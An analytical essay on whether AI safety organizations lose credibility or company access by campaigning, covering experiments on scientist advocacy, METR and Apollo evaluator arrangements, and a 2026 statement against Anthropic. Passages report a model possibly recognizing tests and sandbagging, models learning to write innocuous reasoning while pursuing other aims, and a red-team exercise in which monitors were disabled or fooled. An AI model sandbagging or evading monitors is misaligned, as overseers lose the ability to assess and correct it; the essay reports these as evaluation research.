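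The AI Impacts surveys illustrate both arguments. The press reported the 2023 results in January 2024, when only a preprint existed. The journal version, published in 2025, kept the main numbers but changed the summary. The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), opened by calling the survey the largest of its kind. In the journal, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues left that out and added that most groups had responded at similar rates. The new summary was more useful, but it appeared more than a year after the headlines.

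Grace says that survey results are much more interesting early than late, which is a fair reason to post a preprint. But the 2024 results didn't appear until September 2026, so avoiding journals does not guarantee fast publication. AI Impacts' website for them, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls the survey the largest at the time, even though the same page lists the previous year's survey of 2,778 people. A reviewer would probably have caught this. The UCL team, which has no connection to any campaign for a halt, also announced its 3 percent figure months before its full paper came out.

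Campaigners sometimes seek outside review, as MIRI did with its governance papers at the ICML workshop. AI companies can be more restrictive, because they control what their employees publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers therefore avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. A former researcher there described "a much, much lower bar" for optimistic claims than for claims about the downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but they describe a commercial goal, rather than a political one, influencing both the choice of question and the headline.

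The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and does not campaign, made a similar mistake in a headline result. It asked its panel what share of fellow panelists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23 percent, and the institute reported this as the probability of rapid progress. Readers objected, and the institute then corrected its report and its forum post, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

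## What experiments show about the credibility of scientists who campaign

A scientist who calls for action on a problem usually keeps the public's trust, and sometimes gains a little. The scientist loses more trust by recommending a measure that many people dislike, siding with a political party or breaking the law. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which Americans read about an invented scientist and rated that person. None tested a campaigning organization, so they are only indirect evidence of how much trust MIRI or ControlAI might lose.

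### Recommending a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post promoting an interview with him. The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* gives the number of participants as 1,235. Each read one of six posts, in which Wilson either reported a new finding, described the risks of climate change, set out the pros and cons of several policies, called for action without naming a policy, argued for limiting carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants, or argued for building more nuclear plants.

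Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility, and the science news magazine Eos reported that the drop was slight. The journal's publisher concluded in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) that people object when a scientist endorses a specific position. That explanation is incomplete, because a limit on coal emissions is also specific, and endorsing it did not measurably lower Wilson's credibility. Kotcher's team thought the choice of issue mattered more than the act of advocating. One of Kotcher's co-authors advised scientists to be more cautious about advocating specific policies that are unpopular, in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*.

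The experiment could easily have missed a small cost. Researchers often express the difference between two groups as

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size *d*, a study like this needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. Six equal groups would have had about 206 people each, enough to detect a *d* of about 0.28. A cost half that size would usually have gone unnoticed.

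*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of controversy by showing 2,453 Americans a newspaper opinion piece by the same Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger, another also proposed a law to warn the public, and a third proposed a law to regulate or mandate a solution. For flu, the mild proposal was to put up signs about hand washing, and the strong one was to make everyone get a flu shot every year.

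Advocating compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale (*d* of about 0.27). Advocating the mandate on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and advocating the mandates on climate and marijuana made no clear difference. The mild proposals raised Wilson's credibility on climate and severe weather. In *Correction*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019) replaced several figures after finding errors in their data, but every significant result held up.

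Participants considered compulsory flu shots the most controversial of the four mandates and the severe weather mandate the least, which fits the idea that controversy is what reduces credibility. Their beliefs about Wilson's motives also accounted for part of the effect, especially whether they thought he wanted to serve the public or persuade it.

Campaigning for an uncontroversial cause can even make a scientist more credible. Van Sebille and colleagues asked 996 Dutch adults to read either a neutral or an advocating text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, although they felt no more inclined to change their gardens. The advocating text also mentioned that its author had removed the tiles from his own garden, so some readers may have found him more credible because he followed his own advice. There were also signs of a small split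 in the audience, with people who had little concern about climate change tending to find the advocate less credible than the neutral author.

### Taking a political side

Kotcher's participants rated all of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) tested the effect of making a scientist's politics obvious. They built profiles of invented academics from real tweets, varying their political leaning, seniority, university, gender and field. A representative sample of 1,700 Americans rated the profiles, and a replication with another 2,000 participants gave the same main results.

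People found neutral academics the most credible, and credibility fell as the political posts grew stronger. Compared with a neutral academic, a moderate Democrat was 7 percent less credible, a strong Democrat 11 percent less, a moderate Republican 9 percent less, and a strong Republican 39 percent less. People were also 42 percent less willing to read an opinion piece by the strong Republican.

These averages depend heavily on who was judging. Democratic participants rated neutral and Democratic academics about equally but trusted Republican ones less. Republican participants generally preferred moderate Republicans. In a separate test, 135 journalists from several countries rated Republican scientists 33 percent less credible than neutral ones. The difference for Democratic scientists was 5 percent, too small to distinguish from chance, probably because many of the journalists were liberal.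 A campaign that depends on press coverage could therefore suffer much more from one party label than from the other.

Scientists can lose credibility even when they only share research. In another task, Alabrese and colleagues had people judge economists who shared research on politically charged topics without signaling a party. Republicans found these economists less credible when the research conflicted with their views, while Democrats found them more credible when it matched theirs. Some of the loss of credibility that people attribute to campaigning may come from working on a divisive subject.

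Real events can divide an audience in the same way. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey taken just before and after the 2017 March for Science, a set of rallies in the United States. Liberals came to view scientists more favorably and conservatives less favorably, so an average across the two groups could have shown no change.

### Joining protests and breaking the law

The most direct evidence on activism comes from two studies that Thürmer and colleagues ran themselves. In the rally study, conducted in July 2024, 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists. One belonged to activist groups, attended rallies and wrote to politicians. The other wrote articles and gave interviews as a "neutral expert."

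The arrest study, in September 2025, had 636 Americans read about a scientist who organized street protests and had recently been arrested for trying to block freight trains. They compared this person with one who taught classes and organized lectures. The team preregistered the study, publishing its hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterward.

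| Rating | Activist | Non-activist | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rally study** | | | |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.44 | 5.65 | 0.15 |
| Hypocrisy (1–7) | 2.95 | 2.77 | 0.10 |
| Agreement with the message (1–7) | 5.35 | 5.43 | 0.05, not significant |
| **Arrest study** | | | |
| Expertise (1–7) | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Credibility of findings (0–10) | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
| Hypocrisy (1–7) | 2.49 | 1.75 | 0.52 |
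| Trust in the scientist's field (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |
| Intention to act (0–10) | 6.31 | 6.99 | 0.23 |

The effects in the rally study are very small. With a *d* of 0.15 and bell-shaped ratings, a randomly chosen competence rating of the activist would be lower than a randomly chosen rating of the other scientist about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if activism made no difference. The activist was no less persuasive, and seemed just as honest and sincere.

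The effects in the arrest study are much larger. By the same calculation, the arrested scientist would get the lower expertise rating about 67 percent of the time. Thürmer and colleagues describe the negative effects of activism in their abstract as "small but reliable," which fits the rally study but understates the arrest findings. Participants also trusted the scientist's whole field a little less and were less inclined to save energy or buy sustainable products. Even so, they rated the arrested scientist well above the midpoint of the expertise scale.

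The two studies can't show how much of the difference is due to breaking the law, because the arrested scientist had also organized protests, and the comparison scientist was a public communicator in one study and a teacher in the other. In the rally study, the activist said that there was no strong divide between "my research world and my activist world." Participants may have objected to this statement more than to the rallies, so an activist who kept the two apart might have lost less credibility.

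The choice of comparison also helps explain why earlier researchers found no loss of credibility. In a 2024 experiment with college students, Friedman described a scientist who either committed civil disobedience or took part in public life in less disruptive ways, and found no difference in credibility. Thürmer and colleagues reused Friedman's description of the scientist's arrest, and their participants rated the scientist similarly. They found a loss of credibility only because they added a comparison with a scientist who did no activism.

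Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, also found no loss of credibility when a scientist joined a protest rather than only endorsing it. They showed 2,856 Americans a climate protest that was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience. In one version only ordinary citizens protested, in another a scientist endorsed the protest, and in the third the scientist joined it. Endorsing a protest is already a public stand, so the study doesn't show whether either scientist was less credible than a neutral one would have been.

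Dablander and colleagues also found no fall in the credibility of environmental scientists in general, which seems to conflict with the drop in trust found in the arrest study. That difference may have arisen because reading about a dedicated teacher raised trust in the field, rather than because reading about an arrest lowered it. Thürmer and colleagues measured trust in science in general beforehand, but trust in the scientist's own field only afterward, so their results can't show which happened.

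An arrest reduced the credibility of a scientist's findings much more among people who did not consider themselves activists. Their credibility rating fell from 7.79 to 5.98 out of 10, while the rating from self-described activists fell from 8.88 to 8.10. The drop was also larger among people who trusted science less to begin with. Activists who judge a protest by their friends' reactions will therefore tend to underestimate how much credibility they lose with everyone else.

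### What the public says it wants

Most people say they are comfortable with scientists getting involved in policy. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. In the survey, 83 percent wanted scientists to communicate with the public. Only 23 percent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 21 percent disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. Around a quarter took no side.

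Support for advocacy in general may not extend to every scientist who advocates. People who sincerely want scientists to advocate for policies may be picturing policies they already like. Beall's participants would probably have given similar answers in a survey, yet they trusted Wilson less when he wanted to make flu shots compulsory. Support also differs by party. In one American survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67 percent of Democrats but 35 percent of Republicans thought scientists should take an active role in policy debates.

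Scientists seem to overestimate how much political posts damage their credibility with the public. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the damage, and the scientists expected more than the experiment had found. Many said they hesitated to share political views online. The scientists were more comfortable with opinions within a scientist's own expertise, which they expected to help a reputation slightly more than harm it.

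Scientists may worry more about how their colleagues will react to campaigning than about how the public will. Colleagues were the main concern among the 47 people whom Messling et al. interviewed in 2018. One interviewee said a senior researcher had publicly accused the interviewee's group of seeking fame. Several younger scientists wanted to speak out more but planned to wait until they had built a reputation. Interviewees also doubted that speaking as private citizens would solve the problem, because audiences still saw them as experts.

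Some interviewees also saw problems with staying silent. Some said that others had taken their silence as support for the opposing side, and some thought it unethical to know about a danger and not warn people. These interviews explain why scientists hold back, but they don't measure how much standing anyone lost among their peers. Measuring that would require an experiment on peers, and all the experiments described here tested members of the public or journalists.

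### Why some acts cost more than others

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings disappears once you separate general calls for action from recommendations of specific measures. Most people can agree that a problem needs action without giving anything up. When a scientist recommends a specific measure, people who dislike it may question the scientist's motives or judgment instead of their own opinion, as with compulsory flu shots. The recommendation can also improve the scientist's standing among people who like the measure.

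When a scientist sides with a party, its opponents have a reason to suspect that the scientist's politics came before the evidence. Taking sides can also reassure the party's supporters, so the overall effect depends on the audience. People can judge a scientist for breaking the law without knowing anything about the science. That may be why the arrested scientist was rated worse on every measure, including honesty and concern for others, while the scientist who attended rallies was rated only slightly worse on competence and hypocrisy.

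The researchers used different scales and comparisons, so the effects in these experiments can't be ranked precisely. Alabrese and colleagues, for instance, report percentages, which can't be converted into *d* without knowing how much the ratings varied. The figures above therefore don't show whether a strong partisan post damages a scientist's credibility more or less than an arrest.

Credibility also differs from influence, so a campaign could lose credibility and still achieve its goal. In the Dutch garden study, the advocate gained credibility but did not inspire more action. Dablander and colleagues found that a scientist's support for a protest neither reduced public support for oil and gas drilling nor increased support for the activists. The students in Friedman's study, however, worried more about climate change after reading about an arrested scientist. As Thürmer and colleagues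 point out, disruptive protest may work by attracting press coverage or pressuring decision-makers, even if it makes the protesters less popular.

### How far this applies to AI

Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used national surveys from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. On a five-point scale, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness in February 2025, while climate scientists had scored 3.62 in November 2023. The gap in perceived competence was much smaller, with AI scientists at 3.65 and climate scientists at 3.83. AI scientists' lowest score, 2.33, was on a question about unintended consequences.

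It is unclear what this means for people who campaign about AI risk, because survey respondents answered questions about AI scientists as one group, and many probably thought of those who build the technology. Someone who warns about AI could share these developers' poor reputation or benefit from the contrast with them. The public's worry about unintended consequences suggests that people would be receptive to such warnings, though not necessarily to a ban.

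A speaker's credibility may depend heavily on what they stand to lose. Beall and colleagues cite a well-established finding that people put more trust in communicators who seem to act against their own interests. An engineer at an AI company who asks the government to slow the company down fits that description, but even a sincere employee of a group that raises money to campaign for a halt does not.

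Views of AI scientists were also far less partisan than views of climate scientists. Political ideology explained about 31 percent of the variation in people's views of climate scientists but only 2 percent for AI scientists in 2025. The gap between liberals and conservatives was 1.32 points for climate scientists and 0.28 for AI scientists. A call to regulate AI was therefore less likely to seem partisan, so the partisan penalties that Alabrese and colleagues measured may have been smaller for AI. But the last of these surveys came before some of the most visible political fights over AI, including the one over the American bill to ban superintelligence. If one party takes up AI regulation as its cause, the climate results could become a better guide to how people judge AI scientists who campaign.

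A ban on superintelligence is a specific demand, and it would forbid something many companies want to build, so it resembles compulsory flu shots more than a general call for action. Kotcher's reassuring results for mild advocacy therefore apply better to a researcher who says AI risk deserves attention than to MIRI. Whether demanding a ban would reduce credibility with the public depends on how controversial people find the demand. Researchers can measure this in advance, as Beall's team did for its proposals.

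The results on honesty are more encouraging for MIRI, which was willing to lose some standing as an expert body to keep its reputation for straight talking. In the rally study, the activist scored 5.53 for morality, which covered honesty and sincerity, and the other scientist scored 5.55. The survey of about 900 people in the United States and Germany that found a loss of perceived objectivity found no loss of perceived honesty. These results roughly match what MIRI expected, but both concern individual climate scientists.

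An organization may lose more credibility by campaigning than an individual scientist would. People know that a scientist has a life outside work and may excuse a political opinion as a private matter. When an organization exists partly to get a policy adopted, its opinion is harder to separate from its research, and readers may know the organization only through its campaign. But unlike a lone scientist, an organization can hire researchers who take no part in campaigning.

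The effect could also grow or shrink over time. Every experiment here measured reactions within minutes of participants reading a text. Real audiences may forget a single statement, or they may hear the same demand for years until they see the organization only as an advocate. Van Sebille and colleagues note that repeated exposure to advocacy might even raise credibility in the long run, but no researchers in these studies followed participants long enough to check.

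The reactions of officials and fellow researchers are even harder to predict. Bhatti and Wald (2026), in *There is not one public*, sorted 927 Americans into five groups by how credible they found scientists, from enthusiasts to people who felt estranged from science. All five groups rated scientists' competence above their integrity and goodwill. If even the general public varies this much, its average reaction is a poor guide to how a senator's staff or the reviewers of a technical paper would react. Lawmakers may also be more used to advocates and discount what they hear accordingly.

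### An experiment on AI safety organizations

The most useful experiment would keep the research the same and change only what people know about the organization behind it. Participants would read a short report, attributed to an invented nonprofit, about a safety test on an AI model. One version would describe the nonprofit as a group that only does research. The other three would describe it as a group that also recommends safety standards, one that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one whose staff have been in trouble with the police for blocking an AI company's entrance.

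The researchers should also vary the result. Half the participants would read that the model resisted shutdown in many tests, which would help a campaign for a ban, and the other half would read that it never did. If participants doubted only the alarming result when it came from campaigners, they would be making a reasonable allowance for the organization's interests. But they should believe the reassuring result at least as readily as if it came from a neutral group, so if they doubted that too, campaigning would have damaged the organization's ability to inform them about anything.

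Participants should rate the organization's expertise, honesty and intentions separately, then estimate how likely the result is to be true. Machine-learning researchers could review the full methods, which would show whether they judge the same work more harshly when a campaigner's name is on it. Legislative staff could say whether they would invite the organization to give a briefing.

Four kinds of organization and two results make eight versions. Detecting an effect as small as the one on competence in the rally study would take about 710 people per version by the rule of 16/*d*², or nearly 5,700 members of the public in total. Nobody could recruit that many legislative staff. With only two versions, the pure research group and the one that wants a ban, about 130 staff would be enough to detect a *d* of 0.5, close to what the arrest study found. A smaller effect on officials could still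 matter, but finding it would take several such studies or years of repeated surveys of the same people.

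## Access to AI companies and the cost of criticizing them

There is no clear public case of an AI company cutting off a safety organization's access for campaigning. This is only weak evidence that campaigning doesn't put access at risk, because the groups that campaign hardest had little access to begin with, and the evaluators with the most access don't campaign. The hardest recent test of these relationships came on November 18, 2026, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company." Leaders of MIRI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) signed it. Its website listed no signatories from METR or Apollo Research.

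### What each kind of access allows

Much AI safety research, such as MIRI's work on verifying chip calculations, needs no special access, but some depends on a company's help.

| Access | Who gets it | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | anyone | run benchmarks, look for ways around safeguards |
| Downloadable model | anyone, if the company releases it | study the model's inner workings, retrain it |
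| Pre-release model | outsiders the company invites | measure dangerous abilities before launch |
| Hidden reasoning and internal documents | a few evaluators | look for signs of deception, check the company's own safety case |
| Internal systems and staff | very few evaluators | test how well the company monitors its own AI agents |

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why seeing only a new model's answers may not be enough to judge whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's o1 reasoned at length before it answered, but OpenAI kept that reasoning hidden. Such a model could recognize one of METR's tests, work out that OpenAI would not want it to look too dangerous, and deliberately do a mediocre job. An evaluator who saw only the answers would then give a dangerous model the same score as a harmless one. Barnes thought o1 probably wasn't doing this, but the test couldn't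 rule it out.

Reading a model's reasoning helps an evaluator only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. If a company has trained the model to avoid suspicious-looking thoughts, the model may learn to write harmless ones while it works toward something else. The evaluator therefore also needs to know how the company trained the model, and only the company can provide that information.

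Barnes also thinks that a test just before release comes too late. By then the company has a model that someone could steal or misuse, and it has spent so much money that it will be reluctant to leave the model unused. She would prefer outsiders to assess the risk before a large training run, based on how close existing models are to dangerous abilities and whether safeguards will be ready in time. She suggests that delaying a release could do harm, because a company can usually withdraw a released model and outside experts can at least examine it, but outsiders may not know about a much stronger model that the company uses only internally.

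METR has begun to do some of this internal work, with two studies that no one could have done through a public interface. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which one of its employees carried out with someone from Redwood Research. They also found new vulnerabilities.

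### What METR and Apollo agree to

AI companies decide which evaluators get access to their models, and their early terms gave evaluators few rights. METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. The companies did not formally commit to considering the results before release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes these tests as informal pilots or research collaborations that should not count as audits, partly because METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

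METR can now publish much more. In 2026 it released summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and several reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and told them it was not asking for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. The companies still had some control because they could ask for redactions and METR had offered them a "silent exit" from the project.

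METR accepts free access from AI companies but no money, while Apollo Research charges them for evaluations. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes acknowledged that free access was a conflict of interest, as were the donations METR still accepted from AI company employees at the time. Apollo argues that evaluators should earn a fair fee, as they do in older industries. It takes no other grants or investments from a company it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in that company off the project.

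An evaluator depends on a company's goodwill whether the company pays it or gives it free access. A paying company can hire someone else next time, and a company that gives free access can withdraw it. A paid evaluator has a contract, which might protect it for the length of a project. But METR doesn't charge companies, so it can criticize one without losing a customer.

Both groups also limit what they share. Apollo treats every new project as highly confidential by default, and staff have to justify sharing more. Apollo says this is mainly for security, since some findings could help people who would misuse them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes using codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models. At METR, only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model writes, and new staff practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

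Companies have good reasons to insist on such rules. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, although the key worked only for public models and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A company may turn away a small nonprofit because it doubts the nonprofit can keep secrets, regardless of the nonprofit's politics.

METR's rules also say that staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information, and should make specific points rather than blanket statements. For example, an employee may say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but should not say that no company comes close to having a certain ability. The rule against blanket statements makes sense for people who may have seen an unreleased model, because a sweeping remark could reveal what they know. It also means that staff rarely tell the public whether they think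 a company is safe overall, though METR can still do so in official communications.

### The charges against Anthropic

CAIS released the statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories object that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first." They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests.

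*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes three more detailed charges by CAIS. CAIS said that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. It also said that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. Finally, it accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

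Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered much of this a month earlier in a long reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the exchange. Amodei defended Anthropic's change to its pause commitments as necessary for flexibility. He listed steps that had lost the company money or political goodwill, such as supporting California's AI safety law SB 53, delaying the release of Mythos, and blocking biological misuse more aggressively. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is a leading company.

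The charge about lobbying is harder to settle. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. But Calvin also criticized a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded the company could have handled it better. Anthropic has supported some safety laws and tried to limit others, and the statement mentions only its efforts to limit them.

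After the statement came out, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company had tried to show it is possible to "build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and remained true to its vision. This general defense doesn't address the specific charges, and Amodei's argument doesn't fully answer the first one. Leading the industry makes the world safer if rivals copy Anthropic's precautions, but more dangerous if they mainly respond by going faster. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows, whom he did not name, consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

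### Who signed

The website listed about 90 people at first, and *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Thomas Dietterich, the critic of AI Impacts' survey. Both Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and the founder of PauseAI signed.

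People with such different views probably had different reasons for signing. Someone who wants AI to be open to everyone may object to Anthropic's power, while ControlAI objects to any company building superintelligence. They could all sign the statement partly because it doesn't propose a law or tell Anthropic what to do. The number of signatures shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it is poor evidence about how dangerous the company's models are.

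CAIS was not entirely clear about its part in this. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said that it had "joined" a coalition in signing the statement. Six days later, it reported in its newsletter that it had led the effort. The statement's website gave CAIS addresses for inquiries, so CAIS wasn't hiding its role, but someone who read only the press release could have thought it was just one of many signatories.

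Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, has claimed that other AI safety groups agreed with the statement in private but feared for their relationships or funding. He did not name the groups, so nobody can check the claim. It is plausible, since a group that kept quiet out of fear would be unlikely to say so publicly. But Hendrycks organized the statement, and people who organize petitions tend to prefer thinking that others were afraid to thinking that they disagreed.

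The first list of names is consistent with his claim but doesn't prove it. It included MIRI's president, ControlAI's chief executive and three leaders of FLI, and nobody from METR, Apollo or Redwood Research, which all do work that depends on the companies' cooperation. The list had less than a tenth of the eventual signatories, so some employees of those three organizations may have signed later, and CAIS may not have asked everyone.

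METR had other reasons not to sign the statement. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" is the kind of blanket statement that METR tells its staff to avoid. METR may also have disagreed with it. In October, Mowshowitz summarized METR's view as questioning the methods in an Anthropic risk report but agreeing that the risk was low. METR had also published another review of Anthropic's work less than two weeks before the statement, and signing would have given the company fair grounds to question the next one. At least one of METR's donors, the investor Geoff Ralston, did sign, so not all of its funders would have objected.

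Checking whether evaluators sign similar statements about companies they don't work with could help separate fear from professional restraint. If they refuse those too, they probably avoid petitions in general.

### Looking for a penalty

If a company punished a critic, outsiders might never find out. Companies don't normally publish lists of the evaluators they turned away. METR also warns staff in its confidentiality rules against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, because this can reveal what they do have. A METR employee who followed the rules would therefore not tell a journalist that a company had just cut off METR's access.

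MIRI and ControlAI are poor test cases for whether AI companies punish critics by withdrawing access, because both groups had little access to lose. Neither MIRI's research nor ControlAI's briefings require much help from the companies.

CAIS is a better case because it had closer ties to the industry, but too little time has passed since November to draw conclusions. Whether Anthropic's researchers still write papers with CAIS, or whether the company gives CAIS early access to a model, would be a better test than Anthropic's use of CAIS's public benchmarks.

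There is some evidence that an evaluator can discuss a company's failures in public and keep working with it. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate about the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. Three weeks later, METR published its study of OpenAI's monitoring systems. The researchers may have finished their work at OpenAI before the hearing, so this doesn't show that OpenAI would have invited them back. Testifying about an incident is also much milder than demanding a ban.

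Amodei wrote in his reply to Calvin that "something would be wrong" if companies as large as Anthropic didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. That is encouraging for critics, but he was talking about criticism in general and made no promise about who would get access.

### A campaigner that grades companies

FLI offers a partial test of whether criticizing AI companies reduces access to them, because it asks the companies it campaigns against to answer a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index. An outside panel of experts grades the companies using their answers and public evidence. In the edition that followed its October 2025 statement on superintelligence, FLI credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with becoming more transparent by filling out the questionnaire. The campaign therefore did not stop these two leading companies from cooperating.

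Answering a questionnaire carries little risk for a company, though, because the company chooses what to write. It may also get a worse grade if it leaves the form blank. Letting an evaluator read internal documents is much riskier. The test shows that companies will deal with a campaigner when it suits them, but not that they would trust one with confidential information.

FLI campaigns, but its grades still varied between companies. Anthropic ranked first with a C in the first edition, in December 2024, and with a C+ in both 2025 editions. Yet FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement against Anthropic, as did David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had served on the grading panel in 2025.

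These positions are compatible, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe. But they could complicate future editions. If Anthropic's grade falls, the company can point out that FLI's leaders had already publicly condemned it. If the grade stays high, other companies may wonder why the best performer received the harshest public criticism.

### Whether evaluators soften their findings

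An organization that depends on access has the opposite problem, since it may soften its criticism of a company to keep that access. The best evidence for this comes from METR, which wrote in its Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It gave the silent exit option as an example. It also set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim.

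METR says several interesting details supporting its main claims were redacted from the public version without a note in the text. The main claims remained, so readers could still learn METR's conclusions but had less evidence to judge them by.

METR replies that accuracy and impartiality are its highest priority in assessing companies. It says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to companies, including weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems. METR describes its compromises, which lets readers allow for them, and few organizations in any field are as open about this.

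Barnes gives another reason for restraint. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer pressed her about gaps in OpenAI's safety reporting, she said she wanted to avoid penalizing a company for being more transparent. If the company that discloses the most also gets the most criticism, its rivals learn to disclose less. This is a good reason for both evaluators and campaigners to be careful about tone, but not to leave out a finding, because a company that can count on leniency has less need to fix the problem.

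There is currently more evidence that access makes evaluators cautious than that campaigning causes groups to lose access. METR has confirmed the first effect, but only unnamed groups could confirm the second. Both could still have the same cause. If evaluators expect companies to shut out harsh critics, they will avoid harsh criticism, and the companies will never have to shut anyone out.

### Access that doesn't depend on an invitation

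Governments can make outside review less dependent on AI companies' goodwill by requiring it. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes an Illinois law signed in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

Even with such a law, auditors still have a reason to please the company if it can choose and pay them, because a harsh report may lose them next year's contract. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, but that would not prevent this, because the company can hire someone else. A regulator could assign the auditors instead, or require a company to explain publicly why it replaced one.

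An audit's usefulness also depends on what the auditor can access. An auditor who sees a company's written policies but not its internal models would face much the same limits as METR did with GPT-4. Annual audits could miss the danger Barnes worries about most, since a company might train a powerful model and use it internally for months before the next audit.

Mandatory audits could give campaigners better evidence about the companies, provided the findings become public. They might also make campaigning riskier for groups that want to do the audits themselves, because a developer could reasonably object to an auditor that has called for a ban on its main product.

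## Funders, financial interests and political attacks

People who cannot check a finding often ask who gains from it. In AI safety they can usually find an answer, because several of the field's main donors invested in AI companies and many of its researchers have worked at them. Staying out of campaigns does not prevent this suspicion. METR does not call for a ban or pause, but it faced loud accusations of partisanship in September 2026.

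Asking about a tester's motives is reasonable, but a motive matters only to the extent that it makes a false report more likely. A neutral tester might report danger for 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If you initially think a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, that tester's report of danger should raise your estimate from 50 to 90 percent. A tester who wants a ban might report danger for 95 percent of dangerous models and 50 percent of safe ones, so the same report should raise your estimate only to about 66 percent. The motive hardly matters if outsiders can repeat the test.

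### Who pays for research and who pays for campaigning

The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. These categories do not include campaigning, but the funder has supported groups that later campaigned, giving MIRI $7.7 million in 2020 and CAIS more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023.

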